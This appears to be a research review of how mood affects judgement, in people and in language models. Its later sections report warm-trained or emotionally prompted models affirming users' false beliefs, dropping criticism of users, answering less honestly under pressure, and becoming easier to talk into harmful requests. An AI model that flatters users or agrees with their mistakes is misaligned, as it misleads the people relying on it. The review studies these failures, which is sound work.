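In a well-known experiment by Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008), 32 students did this task after looking at pictures of desserts or rocks. The desserts made them relatively faster at the small letters, and the effect was very large (partial eta squared = .53). This went against the usual view that pleasant feelings broaden attention, so the researchers proposed that desire narrows attention while contentment broadens it. When Domachowska and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016, people were slower at the large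 letters after appetising pictures but no faster at the small ones.

De Luca, Verschoor and Hommel (2023) ran four repeats online, reported in *No Correlation Between Mood or Motivation and the Processing of Global and Local Information*. The last column of the table shows how many times better a model without the effect accounted for the response times than a model with it.

| Pictures | People | Pause between trials | Evidence against the effect |
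|---|---|---|---|
| Desserts, rocks | 81 | 6 seconds | 5.9 to 1 |
| Food, animals and flowers, objects | 79 | 6 seconds | 14.5 to 1 |
| Desserts, rocks | 80 | 18–20 seconds | 5.2 to 1 |
| Food, animals and flowers, objects | 80 | 18–20 seconds | 14.2 to 1 |

The first experiment found more errors on the large letters after desserts, but the third experiment, which used the original study's longer pause, did not.

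Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues (2025), in *A registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)*, had a journal approve their methods before they collected data. They used new pictures and analysed data from 204 people. Participants rated the desserts as clearly more pleasant than the rocks and felt more drawn to the desserts, but the pictures made no difference to their attention. Each person's own ratings of the pictures didn't predict their attention either. Participants found large letters faster than small ones, as people normally do (partial eta squared .205), which shows that the task worked.

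Looking at a cake for six seconds is a weak mood induction, so these failures count most directly against the claim about desire. But De Luca and colleagues also asked participants about their mood beforehand. Only one of the ten correlations between positive mood and breadth of attention was significant (r = .28), and one such result can easily occur by chance.

A related claim is that mood affects control of attention. When two targets appear close together in a rapid stream of images, people often miss the second, a lapse called the attentional blink. In 2008, Jefferies and colleagues reported that sad people did best on this task and anxious people worst, with calm and happy people in between. If sadness sharpens attention in this way, it could help listeners ignore misleading cues. In a preregistered repeat, *Mood effects on attentional control*, Tibboel (2017) found no significant interaction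 between the pleasantness of a mood and its arousal, which was the central result of the 2008 study. FORRT's *Emotional Valence and Arousal Interact in Attentional Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replication attempts, lists this as the only repeat on record and classes it as failed.

No preregistered repeat of the 1990 fee experiments appears to have been published. None of the repeats described here covers Forgas's experiments on lie detection or nonsense, so the central claims about mood and gullibility have not been tested by such a repeat.

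The closest thing to a test of the persuasion method is Many Labs 3, a large project summarised in FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*. Across 2,365 people, strong arguments were more convincing than weak ones, with a partial eta squared of .033. An older study had found a larger difference among people who enjoy thinking, but Many Labs 3 did not reliably reproduce this interaction. The fee experiments also depend on the idea that people who think harder respond more to the quality of arguments. The comparison is loose because enjoying thought is a lasting trait, unlike a mood, and because the project measured how good people found the arguments, which mood had not affected in 1990.

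### Does mood act on whichever way of thinking is in use?

Some theorists respond to the conflicting results by dropping the idea that each mood has its own style of thinking. Huntsinger, Isbell and Clore (2014) set out the "go" signal account in full in *The affective control of thought*. On this account, a good mood strengthens whichever style is in use, and a bad mood weakens it. People usually judge quickly and look at the whole, so a good mood usually makes their judgments quicker and more general.

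The textbook chapter *Positive Emotions* reproduces results from one of their experiments, published in 2012, in which people formed an impression of a librarian or a salesperson. In one condition, happy people rated the librarian about 3.5 points lower than the salesperson, while sad people rated the librarian about 1.5 points higher. In another condition, which involved an odour, happy people rated the librarian about 1 point higher, and sad people about 3 points lower. A fixed link between mood and thinking cannot produce this reversal.

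Most of the evidence on gullibility can't decide between this account and the older view that a bad mood makes people careful. The two differ only when people are careful to begin with:

| Thinking before the mood begins | If a bad mood always brings care | If mood acts on the style in use |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | Sad people judge better | Sad people judge better |
| Careful | Sad people judge better | Happy people judge better |

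A good test would first give people a separate task that encourages either careful or casual thinking, and check that the task worked. It would then put them in a happy, neutral or sad mood and have them judge equal numbers of true and false statements, using d′ to compare how well they told the two apart. The researchers would have to state in advance which way of thinking was dominant, because the theory could explain any result if they decided this afterwards.

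The existing evidence gives the flexible account only mixed support. The account does not fit the sad students in the fee experiments, who stayed careful when told to evaluate the arguments. It also has trouble with the letter task. People found the large letters faster in all five of the recent experiments, so attending to the whole was apparently the dominant style, and under the flexible account a good mood should have strengthened it. Only one correlation, reported by De Luca and colleagues, showed any sign of this. A defender could reply that large letters are just easier to see, so finding them faster is weak evidence of how someone prefers to think.

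### How firm the findings are

The best-supported finding is that mildly sad people respond more than mildly happy people to the quality of what they hear, at least when the message is unwelcome and nothing else prompts them to think. Several laboratories have found this with arguments, and more than one has found that sad people detect lies better. The effect is probably real but smaller than the original experiments suggest, because small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate effects, and nobody seems to have published a preregistered repeat.

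It is less certain that the good mood is responsible. In some of the persuasion experiments, happy people did worse than people in an ordinary mood, but in Forgas and East's study of theft denials the two groups did equally badly. The findings on nonsense, clear print and trivia are provisional until a laboratory other than Forgas's repeats them. The claim that cheerful people comply more with requests in general has little support, and the evidence that pleasant feelings broaden attention is now even weaker.

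The claim that unpleasant feelings in general protect people from false beliefs is probably wrong, given the results for anger and the lack of any benefit in the two surveys of feelings and fake news. None of these fake-news studies put anyone in a happy or sad mood, so it is still unknown whether cheering people up makes them believe more fake headlines.

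## Five language models trained to sound warmer

Researchers can compare two versions of a language model much more cleanly than two groups of people, because they can copy a model, change the tone of one copy, and ask both the same questions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models and about 440,000 answers. The warm copies made more mistakes than the originals, and the gap grew when the user had stated a wrong opinion. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and by October other researchers were arguing that much of the increase in mistakes came from the training itself rather than the warmth.

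### How the researchers made the models warmer

The training material came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and chose to share. The researchers filtered out unsuitable content, sorted the rest into six types (such as requests for facts, advice or code) and drew equally from each. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote every reply as if it came from the user's closest friend. The researchers instructed it to show empathy, offer reassurance, use the word "we", keep all the facts and add as little length as possible.

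The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8B and Llama-70B from Meta, Mistral-Small from Mistral, Qwen-32B from Alibaba, and GPT-4o itself. The models' warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the conversations and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions saved after two passes.

To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, to calculate how probable each reply would be after different opening words:

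warmth = log P(reply after "My friend said") − log P(reply after "The stranger said")

The full measure averages over several relationships, such as mentor and lover on one side and enemy and examiner on the other. People also rated the retrained models' replies as warmer, which matters because the score is not reliable by itself. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, compared the score with people's judgements of which of two replies showed more empathy. It agreed with them on only 31% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Empathy is not quite the same as warmth, but a good measure of warmth should match people's judgements of empathy more often than that.

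The questions came from four existing tests. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA covers common falsehoods, and MedQA uses medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded so that, for instance, "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother". They took 500 questions from each of these three. The fourth test, which they call Disinfo, has 125 questions about conspiracy theories and similar claims. The models gave free-form answers, and GPT-4o marked them against a key. In a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o's marks matched one researcher's 90% of the time and another's 86%, while the two researchers' marks matched each other 96% of the time.

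### More mistakes, especially for some users

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy claims and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was an estimated 7.43 points, after allowing for differences between tests and language models.

Some of the errors were failures to give a plain answer. The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model confirmed that they were, while the warm one wrote of "lots of differing opinions". An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes a reply that contradicts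 itself. Asked about the deadliest war in which the United States took no part, the warm GPT-4o named the Second World War, then added that the United States had played a significant role in it. The model evidently had the right information, since it appears in the same reply.

The researchers also asked each question with an added remark about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much depended on the answer. When the user sounded sad ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"), the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap was 6.9 points when the user sounded happy and 7.9 when the user sounded angry, and neither differed significantly from the gap for a plain question. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. These results don't conflict with the finding that sad people often judge claims more carefully,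 because here the sad person asks the question and the model answers it.

In half of the versions, the user also stated a wrong opinion, such as that the capital of France is London. In those versions, the gap averaged 11 points across all the extra remarks and was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

These averages hide large differences between models. The 2025 version of the study gives the increase in errors for each one, in percentage points:

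| Model | Plain question | Wrong opinion | Sad user | Sad user with wrong opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

On questions without an opinion, sadness made the gap much wider in the two Llama models and Qwen-32B, but narrower in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small. The average effect of sadness therefore comes from three of the five models. The researchers asked these same models many versions of 1,625 questions, so the large number of answers is strong evidence about these five models but much weaker evidence about models in general.

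### Where "10 to 30 points" and "40% more likely" come from

The abstract of the *Nature* article gives an increase in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on plain questions was about 7. The higher figures seem to describe the worse combinations of model and situation. Errors rose by 10 points or more in about a third of the 90 combinations in the 2025 tables. Nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B, and the largest increase was 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B with a sad and mistaken user. For GPT-4o, the most capable of the five models, the increase was about 2 to 8 points.

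The press release's phrase "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes" is also confusing. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, a 10% increase in mistakes brings that to 22%, but a 10-percentage-point increase brings it to 30%. The average relative increase across the four tests was actually about 60%, largely because the original models made few mistakes on some of them.

The claim that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm a user's wrong belief also describes a relative increase. In the 2025 tables, the original models gave wrong answers to about 24% of plain questions with a wrong opinion attached, and the warm models to 32%, a relative rise of 37%. Including the versions with extra remarks brings the rise to about 45%. "About 40%" is a fair summary, but it counts every wrong answer to a mistaken user, including some the model would have got wrong anyway.

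### Agreeing more or knowing less

The average error rates of the five models, on questions with no other remark added, show how much the user's opinion contributed:

| Version | No opinion | Wrong opinion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19% | 24% | 5 points |
| Warm | 25% | 32% | 7 points |

A wrong opinion misled the original models on about 5% of questions and the warm ones on about 7%. Across all the situations tested, warmth training added 3.4 points to the effect of a wrong opinion. The other 7.6 points of the 11-point gap between the warm and original models were present even when the user said nothing about the answer. The study therefore provides stronger evidence of lower accuracy in the warm models than of greater sycophancy.

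Even the 3.4 points can be interpreted in two ways, because Ibrahim and colleagues tested only wrong opinions. Suppose an original model endorses 90% of users' correct opinions and 20% of their wrong ones (d′ = 2.12), and warmth training raises the second figure to 30%. If the model now also endorses about 95% of the correct opinions, its d′ is unchanged and it has only become more agreeable. If it still endorses 90% of them, its d′ has fallen to 1.81 and it has become worse at telling correct opinions from wrong ones.

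Researchers sometimes test the effects of both correct and incorrect suggestions from users. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines reward models, which score answers during post-training. It reports how often a wrong suggestion misled a reward model that had been right, and how often a correct suggestion helped one that had been wrong. The first rate ranged from 12% to 87%, depending on the reward model and the test. The same method would show whether warm assistants benefit when users are right.

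Agreeableness can't be the whole explanation for the warm models' worse performance. A plain question can suggest an answer, such as whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, and an agreeable model might go along with it. But the warm models also did worse on trivia and medical exam questions, most of which don't suggest an answer.

Knowing less can also make a model look more agreeable. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models switched to the user's suggestion more often when their first answer, given without any hint from the user, was wrong than when it was right, presumably because they were less sure of it. If warmth training weakened a model's factual knowledge, the model might also abandon its remaining correct answers more easily.

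However, agreement also seems to have its own mechanism. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry a user's opinion. Attention heads are small components that move information from one part of a text to another. Switching off a few of them in the early layers greatly reduced agreement and left factual accuracy largely intact. Nobody appears to have tried this on a warm model. If warmth training acts on these heads, switching them off should remove the part of the gap that depends on the user's opinion and leave the rest.

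### Other explanations the researchers checked

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most scores barely changed. The researchers note one exception, Llama-8B, which fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. GPT-4o also lost 2.1 points on MMLU, which is small but more than the margin of error. On the whole, the warm models kept their knowledge and their ability to reason. The researchers suggest that the problem may arise only when a model writes a reply in its own words, because picking a letter from a list leaves little room for warmth.

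The warm models refused harmful requests from the AdvBench test set about as often as the originals, so the training did not appear to have weakened their safeguards. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) used the same kind of warm rewriting to train four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and two of them became easier to talk into following harmful instructions. When Cheung and Yang made the users in the training conversations blunt and sceptical, and the replies both warm and calming, all four models became safer than the originals. The effect of warm training may therefore depend on the kind of conversation in which the warmth appears.

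Refusals also affect the accuracy figures. Except on the conspiracy questions, the researchers left out any answer containing a phrase such as "I cannot" or "as an AI". On medical questions, this removed 633 of the original Llama-70B's 14,000 answers but only 50 of the warm version's. If the original model had mostly declined the hardest cases, leaving them out made it look more accurate than it was. This could explain up to about 4 points of the gap in medical accuracy for the two Llama models, but not the gaps for Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small, which rarely refused medical questions before or after the training.

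Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies were slightly more often wrong. Each 100 fewer characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points higher, so length explains only about half a point of the gap in error rates, which was 6.99 points after adjusting for length. This adjustment may be too small. Part of a warm reply is sympathy, so it can contain less information than another reply of the same length, and therefore have fewer chances to be marked correct, since GPT-4o accepted an answer if any part of it matched the key.

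### Training the models to be cold

In the most important control, GPT-4o removed all warmth from the warm replies, and the researchers used the same method to train Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the resulting cold replies. Errors rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13, depending on the model and situation. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was significant in 79% of the comparisons. Training on these conversations therefore did not in itself make the three models less accurate.

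The researchers checked only 50 of the warm replies by hand to see whether the rewriting had changed the facts. Even if all 50 had kept them, up to about 6% of the full set, or some 220 replies, could still have contained altered facts. Cheung and Yang checked 100 of their own examples, also rewritten by GPT-4o, and found that 5 had not kept the original content. But false facts in the training material are unlikely to explain the warm models' lower accuracy, because GPT-4o made the cold replies from the warm ones. Most false statements in the warm set would have passed into the cold set, yet the cold models did not become less accurate.

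Warmth may not have been the only relevant difference between the two sets. The researchers asked for cold replies to be direct and concise as well as unemotional, and they acknowledge that the styles may differ in other ways. They also classed a conversation as a refusal if it contained words such as "I apologize", which would include replies in which ChatGPT apologised after a user corrected it. Warm rewrites would probably keep these apologies and cold ones remove them, so the warm set may have contained more examples of giving way to the user.

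Cold training raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 85%, so it isn't a neutral baseline either. If a terse style can improve scores that much, it could also hide damage done by the conversations themselves.

### Warmth without any training

A system prompt changes a model's tone without changing its weights, so any loss of accuracy it causes can't be training damage. Ibrahim and colleagues gave Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o a prompt based on the instructions for the warm rewriting. Qwen-32B became 4.1 points less accurate on plain questions and 9.3 points less accurate when the user had a wrong opinion. The instruction to be warm must have caused these losses. Llama-70B, however, became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, and 3.7 points less accurate with users who were both sad and wrong.

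Shi and colleagues tried the same prompt on two other models, and the results were just as uneven. Llama-8B's score on medical exam questions fell from 55% to 43%, but its score on school mathematics rose from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the long, detailed prompt happened to help a weak model organise its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, scored lower on both tests. Warm instructions can reduce accuracy without any training, but not in every model or on every task.

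### Training on the same conversations with the tone unchanged

The main criticism by Shi and colleagues is that the *Nature* study lacks a simpler control. To find out what the warm rewriting did, one should also train a model on the same conversations with the replies left as they were. They built a larger set of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and trained three models on it: Llama-8B, and two models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on the tests of knowledge that the two studies share was as follows:

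| Test | Original model | Trained, tone unchanged | Trained, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% |

The models lost about 6 points on average, whether or not the replies they were trained on were warm. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the single questions used for testing. The replies also came from versions of ChatGPT no later than 2023, and newer models trained on them may have picked up some of their faults.

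This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the original result. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and stayed accurate. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, and Llama-8B was also the model that lost the most on MMLU in the *Nature* study. Their tests were also stricter about form, since a trivia answer had to match the key exactly, and a model that had learned to chat could lose marks for its wording. Training the five original models on the unchanged replies and giving them the original tests would settle the matter, but nobody appears to have published this.

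Shi and colleagues also built a training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, and had GPT-4o write warm answers to them. Training on these answers reduced accuracy on the same three tests by less than 1 point on average. A model can therefore learn to sound warm without losing much accuracy, at least when the training material contains good answers to similar questions.

The same experiment gave a different result for honesty. MASK, the source of the *Nature* study's conspiracy questions, also tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states to be true. After the warm training, the share of honest responses fell from 50% to 27% in Llama-8B, from 31% to 22% in Qwen3-8B and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek-R1. When the models were instead trained on the same questions with a tone that varied by subject (direct, firm, professional or warm), the shares were 42%,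 51% and 62% respectively. Being warm about everything therefore went with less honesty in all three models, as Ibrahim and colleagues would predict. The comparison is not conclusive, because it used only 125 questions and GPT-4o wrote the answers separately in each tone, but it does make the title *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* look too strong.

The evidence on sycophancy from these models is less useful. Shi and colleagues used questions about philosophy, politics and language research, in which the user states a view and the model chooses an answer. The original models already chose the user's view about 95% of the time, so warmth could hardly increase agreement. Many of the questions have no agreed answer, and siding with the user on those is not an error.

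Their results on emotional users do not match the *Nature* study either. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions for Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on the three knowledge tests changed by at most 2 points, both in the original models and in the versions trained on the 4,803 warm answers. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since the training was different and the average covers four emotions. On open medical questions, however, the emotional remarks alone reduced the original Llama-8B's accuracy from 43% to 29%. In some cases, the model directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Some errors with distressed users may therefore come from a model responding to the distress instead of the question, rather than from agreeing with a mistake.

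All five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on the leading models of 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that large developers may use more elaborate training that avoids the problem. But they expect many makers of companion and counselling apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like that in the study, so the results may be a better guide to those apps than to the best general assistants.

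### Why warmth might reduce accuracy

One of two possible causes that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest is that kindness and candour often conflict in the human writing that models learn from, as in white lies, so a model that learns to sound warm may also become less likely to contradict people.

This would explain why several of the warm models did worst with sad users, whom people are especially reluctant to correct. Cheung and Yang offer some evidence from inside the models, where they estimated one direction of internal activity for warmth and another for going along with harmful requests. Their conversations with blunt users seemed to make the two directions less alike than ordinary warm training did. They call this evidence only suggestive, and it concerns harmful requests, not false beliefs.

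Kindness doesn't explain the errors on trivia well, though. The correct answer to who led a political party in 2000 wouldn't hurt anyone's feelings, so a friend who knew it would give it. Those errors may come more from chatty replies leaving out information, or from the training damage that Shi and colleagues describe.

The other proposed cause is that the people who rate answers during post-training reward warmth over correctness. There is good evidence that raters reward agreement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, summarises work by Sharma and colleagues in which answers that matched the user's stated view often received higher ratings. The finding in *One Bias After Another* that wrong suggestions swayed reward models is consistent with this, since developers usually train such models on people's choices.

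The warmth training involved no ratings, because the models only learned to imitate rewritten replies. Ratings could have contributed only if earlier post-training had already linked warmth to agreement, so that training for one strengthened the other. All five models had been through post-training before the study began, so the link could have come from either ratings or human writing. Researchers could test this by giving the same warmth training to models that have only learned to predict text. If those models also became more willing to endorse mistakes, human writing would be enough to explain the link.

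## Personalities and moods given to a model by prompt

Developers can also change a model's manner without training it, by describing a character or a mood in the system prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues used a prompt only to check their training results, but other researchers have tested prompts for hundreds of characters and several moods. The model goes back to normal when the text is removed, so the change is temporary, like a mood produced by a film clip.

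### Agreeable characters

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small open models play 275 personas, including a private equity partner who strips failing manufacturers of their assets and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse.

The researchers scored each character's agreeableness with a standard personality questionnaire of 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The model rated how well each statement described the character, and the researchers converted the answers to a score from 0 to 1. They measured sycophancy with 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion, such as that schools should abolish grades, and asks for agreement. A character's sycophancy score was the average of its answers, with agreeing counted as 1, disagreeing as 0, and partly agreeing or partly disagreeing as 0.5. Each model also answered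 as an ordinary assistant with no character, which gave its default score.

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The difference in sycophancy between the more and less agreeable halves ranged from 0.455 to 1.282 standard deviations. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 2.33, for a model whose figure in the results is 0.455.) The effects are smaller than these figures suggest, because most characters had similar sycophancy scores. In OLMo 3 7B, which had the largest effect, the more agreeable half averaged 0.09 and the less agreeable half 0.03.

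Playing a character usually made the same nine models less sycophantic than they were by default. The table shows three of the nine, followed by two models that did not fit the pattern.

| Model | No character | More agreeable half | Less agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
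| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The two results are compatible because one compares kind characters with harsh ones, and the other compares characters with the default model, which plays no character. If 100 users each gave Llama an opinion, it would agree with 36 of them by default, 9 when playing a typical kind character and 1 when playing a typical harsh one, counting two partial agreements as one full agreement. In all nine models, even the more agreeable half of the characters scored below the default on sycophancy.

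Shah and colleagues suggest that a character gives the model something to anchor its answers to. The default assistant may instead already be an extremely agreeable character, so almost any other character would agree less. This fits the finding by Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, that models score high on agreeableness before anyone changes their personality. Giving the default assistant the same questionnaire would test this explanation. Including a bland character with only a name and a home town would also help, since characters with strong professional views may disagree more than an assistant that has none.

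The researchers combine agreeableness and sycophancy in a measure they call the Trait-Truthfulness Gap:

gap = (character's sycophancy − default sycophancy) × (1 + character's agreeableness)

For a Llama character with sycophancy of 0.09 and agreeableness of 0.6, the gap is (0.09 − 0.36) × 1.6 = −0.43, which is also Llama's average. Gemma's average is +0.34. The paper calls a gap above 0.1 "deceptive" and one below −0.1 "truthful".

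The measure can rate one character as more truthful than another even when both agree equally often. Two Llama characters that both score 0.10 for sycophancy get gaps of −0.31 and −0.47 if their agreeableness is 0.2 and 0.8 respectively, so the more agreeable one looks more truthful. The measure's name is also misleading, because the prompts contain opinions rather than facts, and a character who contradicted everyone would count as truthful.

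Another problem with using opinions is that an agreeable character may agree more often because it shares the user's values. A therapist and an asset-stripper, for example, would sincerely disagree about many of the opinions. To rule this out, researchers could present each opinion and its opposite to the same character, since only a sycophant would agree with both. Until someone does this, the resemblance to the French shock experiment, in which agreeable people were more obedient, is only suggestive.

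Warmer prompts can also reduce a model's accuracy more. Shi and colleagues wrote four system prompts ranging from minimal to extreme warmth, and GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6% as the warmth increased.

### Putting a model in a mood

A character is more like a lasting trait than a mood. The method closest to a human mood induction is to give the model an emotional text and then an unrelated task. Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) did this with anxiety in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*. Before each question, they inserted a text of about 100 words on something that causes anxiety, a neutral factual text, or nothing. All six models that had given consistent answers to an anxiety questionnaire scored higher on it after the anxiety-inducing texts than after the neutral ones.

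The models then answered questions that invited a stereotype. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi, and the model has to say who was not comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The models gave more stereotyped answers after the anxious texts than after no text, but the neutral texts led to about the same increase. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores were associated with slightly more stereotyped answers (p = .02), so anxiety may have contributed. Without the neutral texts, the researchers could have attributed the whole increase to anxiety.

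Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, more closely followed the procedure used with people. They had the model write a short scene that would make it happy, sad, angry or anxious, without naming the emotion, and kept the scene in the conversation. When the model was asked to rate the valence and arousal of its state, its ratings were roughly where people place these emotions.

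The model then played a gambling game of 100 draws from four decks of cards, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. In an earlier experiment on people, happy players improved faster at the start than sad ones. In the models, mood made no significant difference on average. Anger changed how soon some models settled on one deck, but not always in the same direction. One version of Qwen2.5-7B settled about 11 draws sooner, whereas the same setup with GPT-OSS 20B settled later. Each condition had only 18 games, so the study could have missed small effects.

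Neither experiment tested belief in claims. Banayeeanzade and colleagues came closer by putting questions with false assumptions to emotional versions of Llama-8B. One question asked for the original name of Google, on the assumption that Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak had developed it. Joyful and angry versions corrected such assumptions less often than the unaltered model. When told that Apple had developed the first smartphone, a joyful version instead named the "Motorola DynaMichie", which does not exist.

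This is weak evidence that a good mood makes a model gullible. Anger did harm too, and the main result comes from steering the model's internal activity, not from prompts. The researchers also warn that their grader models often misjudged emotional answers, so some of the apparent errors may be grading mistakes. The evidence about prompts is clearer for compliance. A model made joyful, whether by a prompt or by steering, was easier to talk into helping with requests it should refuse.

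No published study appears to have put a model in a happy, neutral or sad mood and measured how well it tells true claims from false ones. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) examined the reverse effect. Models read headlines and then reported a simulated mood, which was much more negative after false headlines than after true ones, though this may be only because false headlines are more alarming.

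The direct test would not be hard to run. A model would read a happy, neutral or sad passage, then judge equal numbers of true and false claims. The passages would be the same length and name no emotion. The claims would have to be new, so that the model could not answer from memory. One-word verdicts would avoid the problem with grading, but the test would also need longer answers, like those in which the warm models of the *Nature* study lost accuracy. Researchers could also repeat the fee experiment with its strong and weak arguments.

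### Polite, rude and emotional users

A prompt can also convey the user's tone without telling the model what mood to adopt. The best-known result is that rude prompts improve accuracy, but a larger test found a much smaller difference. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. ChatGPT-4o got 84.8% right when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the larger test, which gave GPT-4o 570 questions with ten runs per tone. Accuracy was 89.0% for rude prompts, 88.7% for polite ones and 88.6% for flattering ones. The difference between rude and polite was about two questions out of 570.

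By contrast, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that very rude prompts gave lower accuracy than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons across GPT, Gemini and Llama models, and higher accuracy in only 5. These comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same rude prompts. The differences were also modest. For example, Llama scored 1.9 percentage points higher on professional law with neutral prompts than with very rude ones.

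Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 pairs of prompts and responses for *No Universal Courtesy* and found that politeness improved average response quality by up to 11%, though not in every language or model. They scored qualities such as clarity, depth and readability, so a politer prompt could have produced a better-written answer that was no more accurate.

Some of the disagreement may come from rewriting the questions. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing the user's emotion before otherwise unchanged questions. On school mathematics, accuracy after a happy sentence and after a sad one differed by at most about 1 point in each of four models. When the researchers paraphrased the questions instead, accuracy fell by up to 8 points. A study that rewrites whole questions to make them polite or rude may therefore be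 measuring the effect of the new wording. The added sentences usually made little difference on the other tests too, but the results varied more on questions about social situations.

The user's feelings seem to matter more when the model has to criticise someone. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* that joyful and encouraging messages made GPT-4o mini more sycophantic. However, they measured sycophancy by asking which of two replies was more positive, and a cheerful message may get a cheerful reply with no false praise. The same messages raised factual accuracy by at most about 2%, while scores without any emotional message varied between groups from 89% to 93%.

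*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers took 200 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models judged each post as a story about somebody else, then replied to it as the user's own story. When replying to the user, the models dropped between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama-70B) of their critical judgements. Sycophancy may not explain all of this drop, because the researchers asked for a judgement only in the version about somebody else.

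When the system prompt also described the user's recent feelings, the share of dropped criticisms rose by a further 12.9 percentage points on average for a lonely user, 10.3 for a distressed one and 7.8 for a joyful one. The difference in the instructions can't explain this further rise. With a second set of posts, containing unpopular opinions, models often avoided taking a position instead of endorsing the user's view. The rate at which GPT-4o switched from disagreement to no position was 63 points higher when the prompt described the user as angry than when it didn't mention the user's feelings.

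Li and colleagues tried seven feelings, some pleasant and some unpleasant, and each made the models more lenient on average about users' behaviour. They did not test a neutral detail for comparison, such as the user having recently moved house. Any personal detail might make a model more lenient, since neutral texts had as much effect as anxious ones in the work by Coda-Forno and colleagues.

### Acting in a mood and being in one

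A model told to be joyful may only be writing what a joyful character would say, just as an actor can play a cheerful fool without being cheerful or foolish. The model's own reports don't show whether this is the case. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues prompted a model to show an emotion, it always picked the matching label from a list, but it could have done so just by following the instruction.

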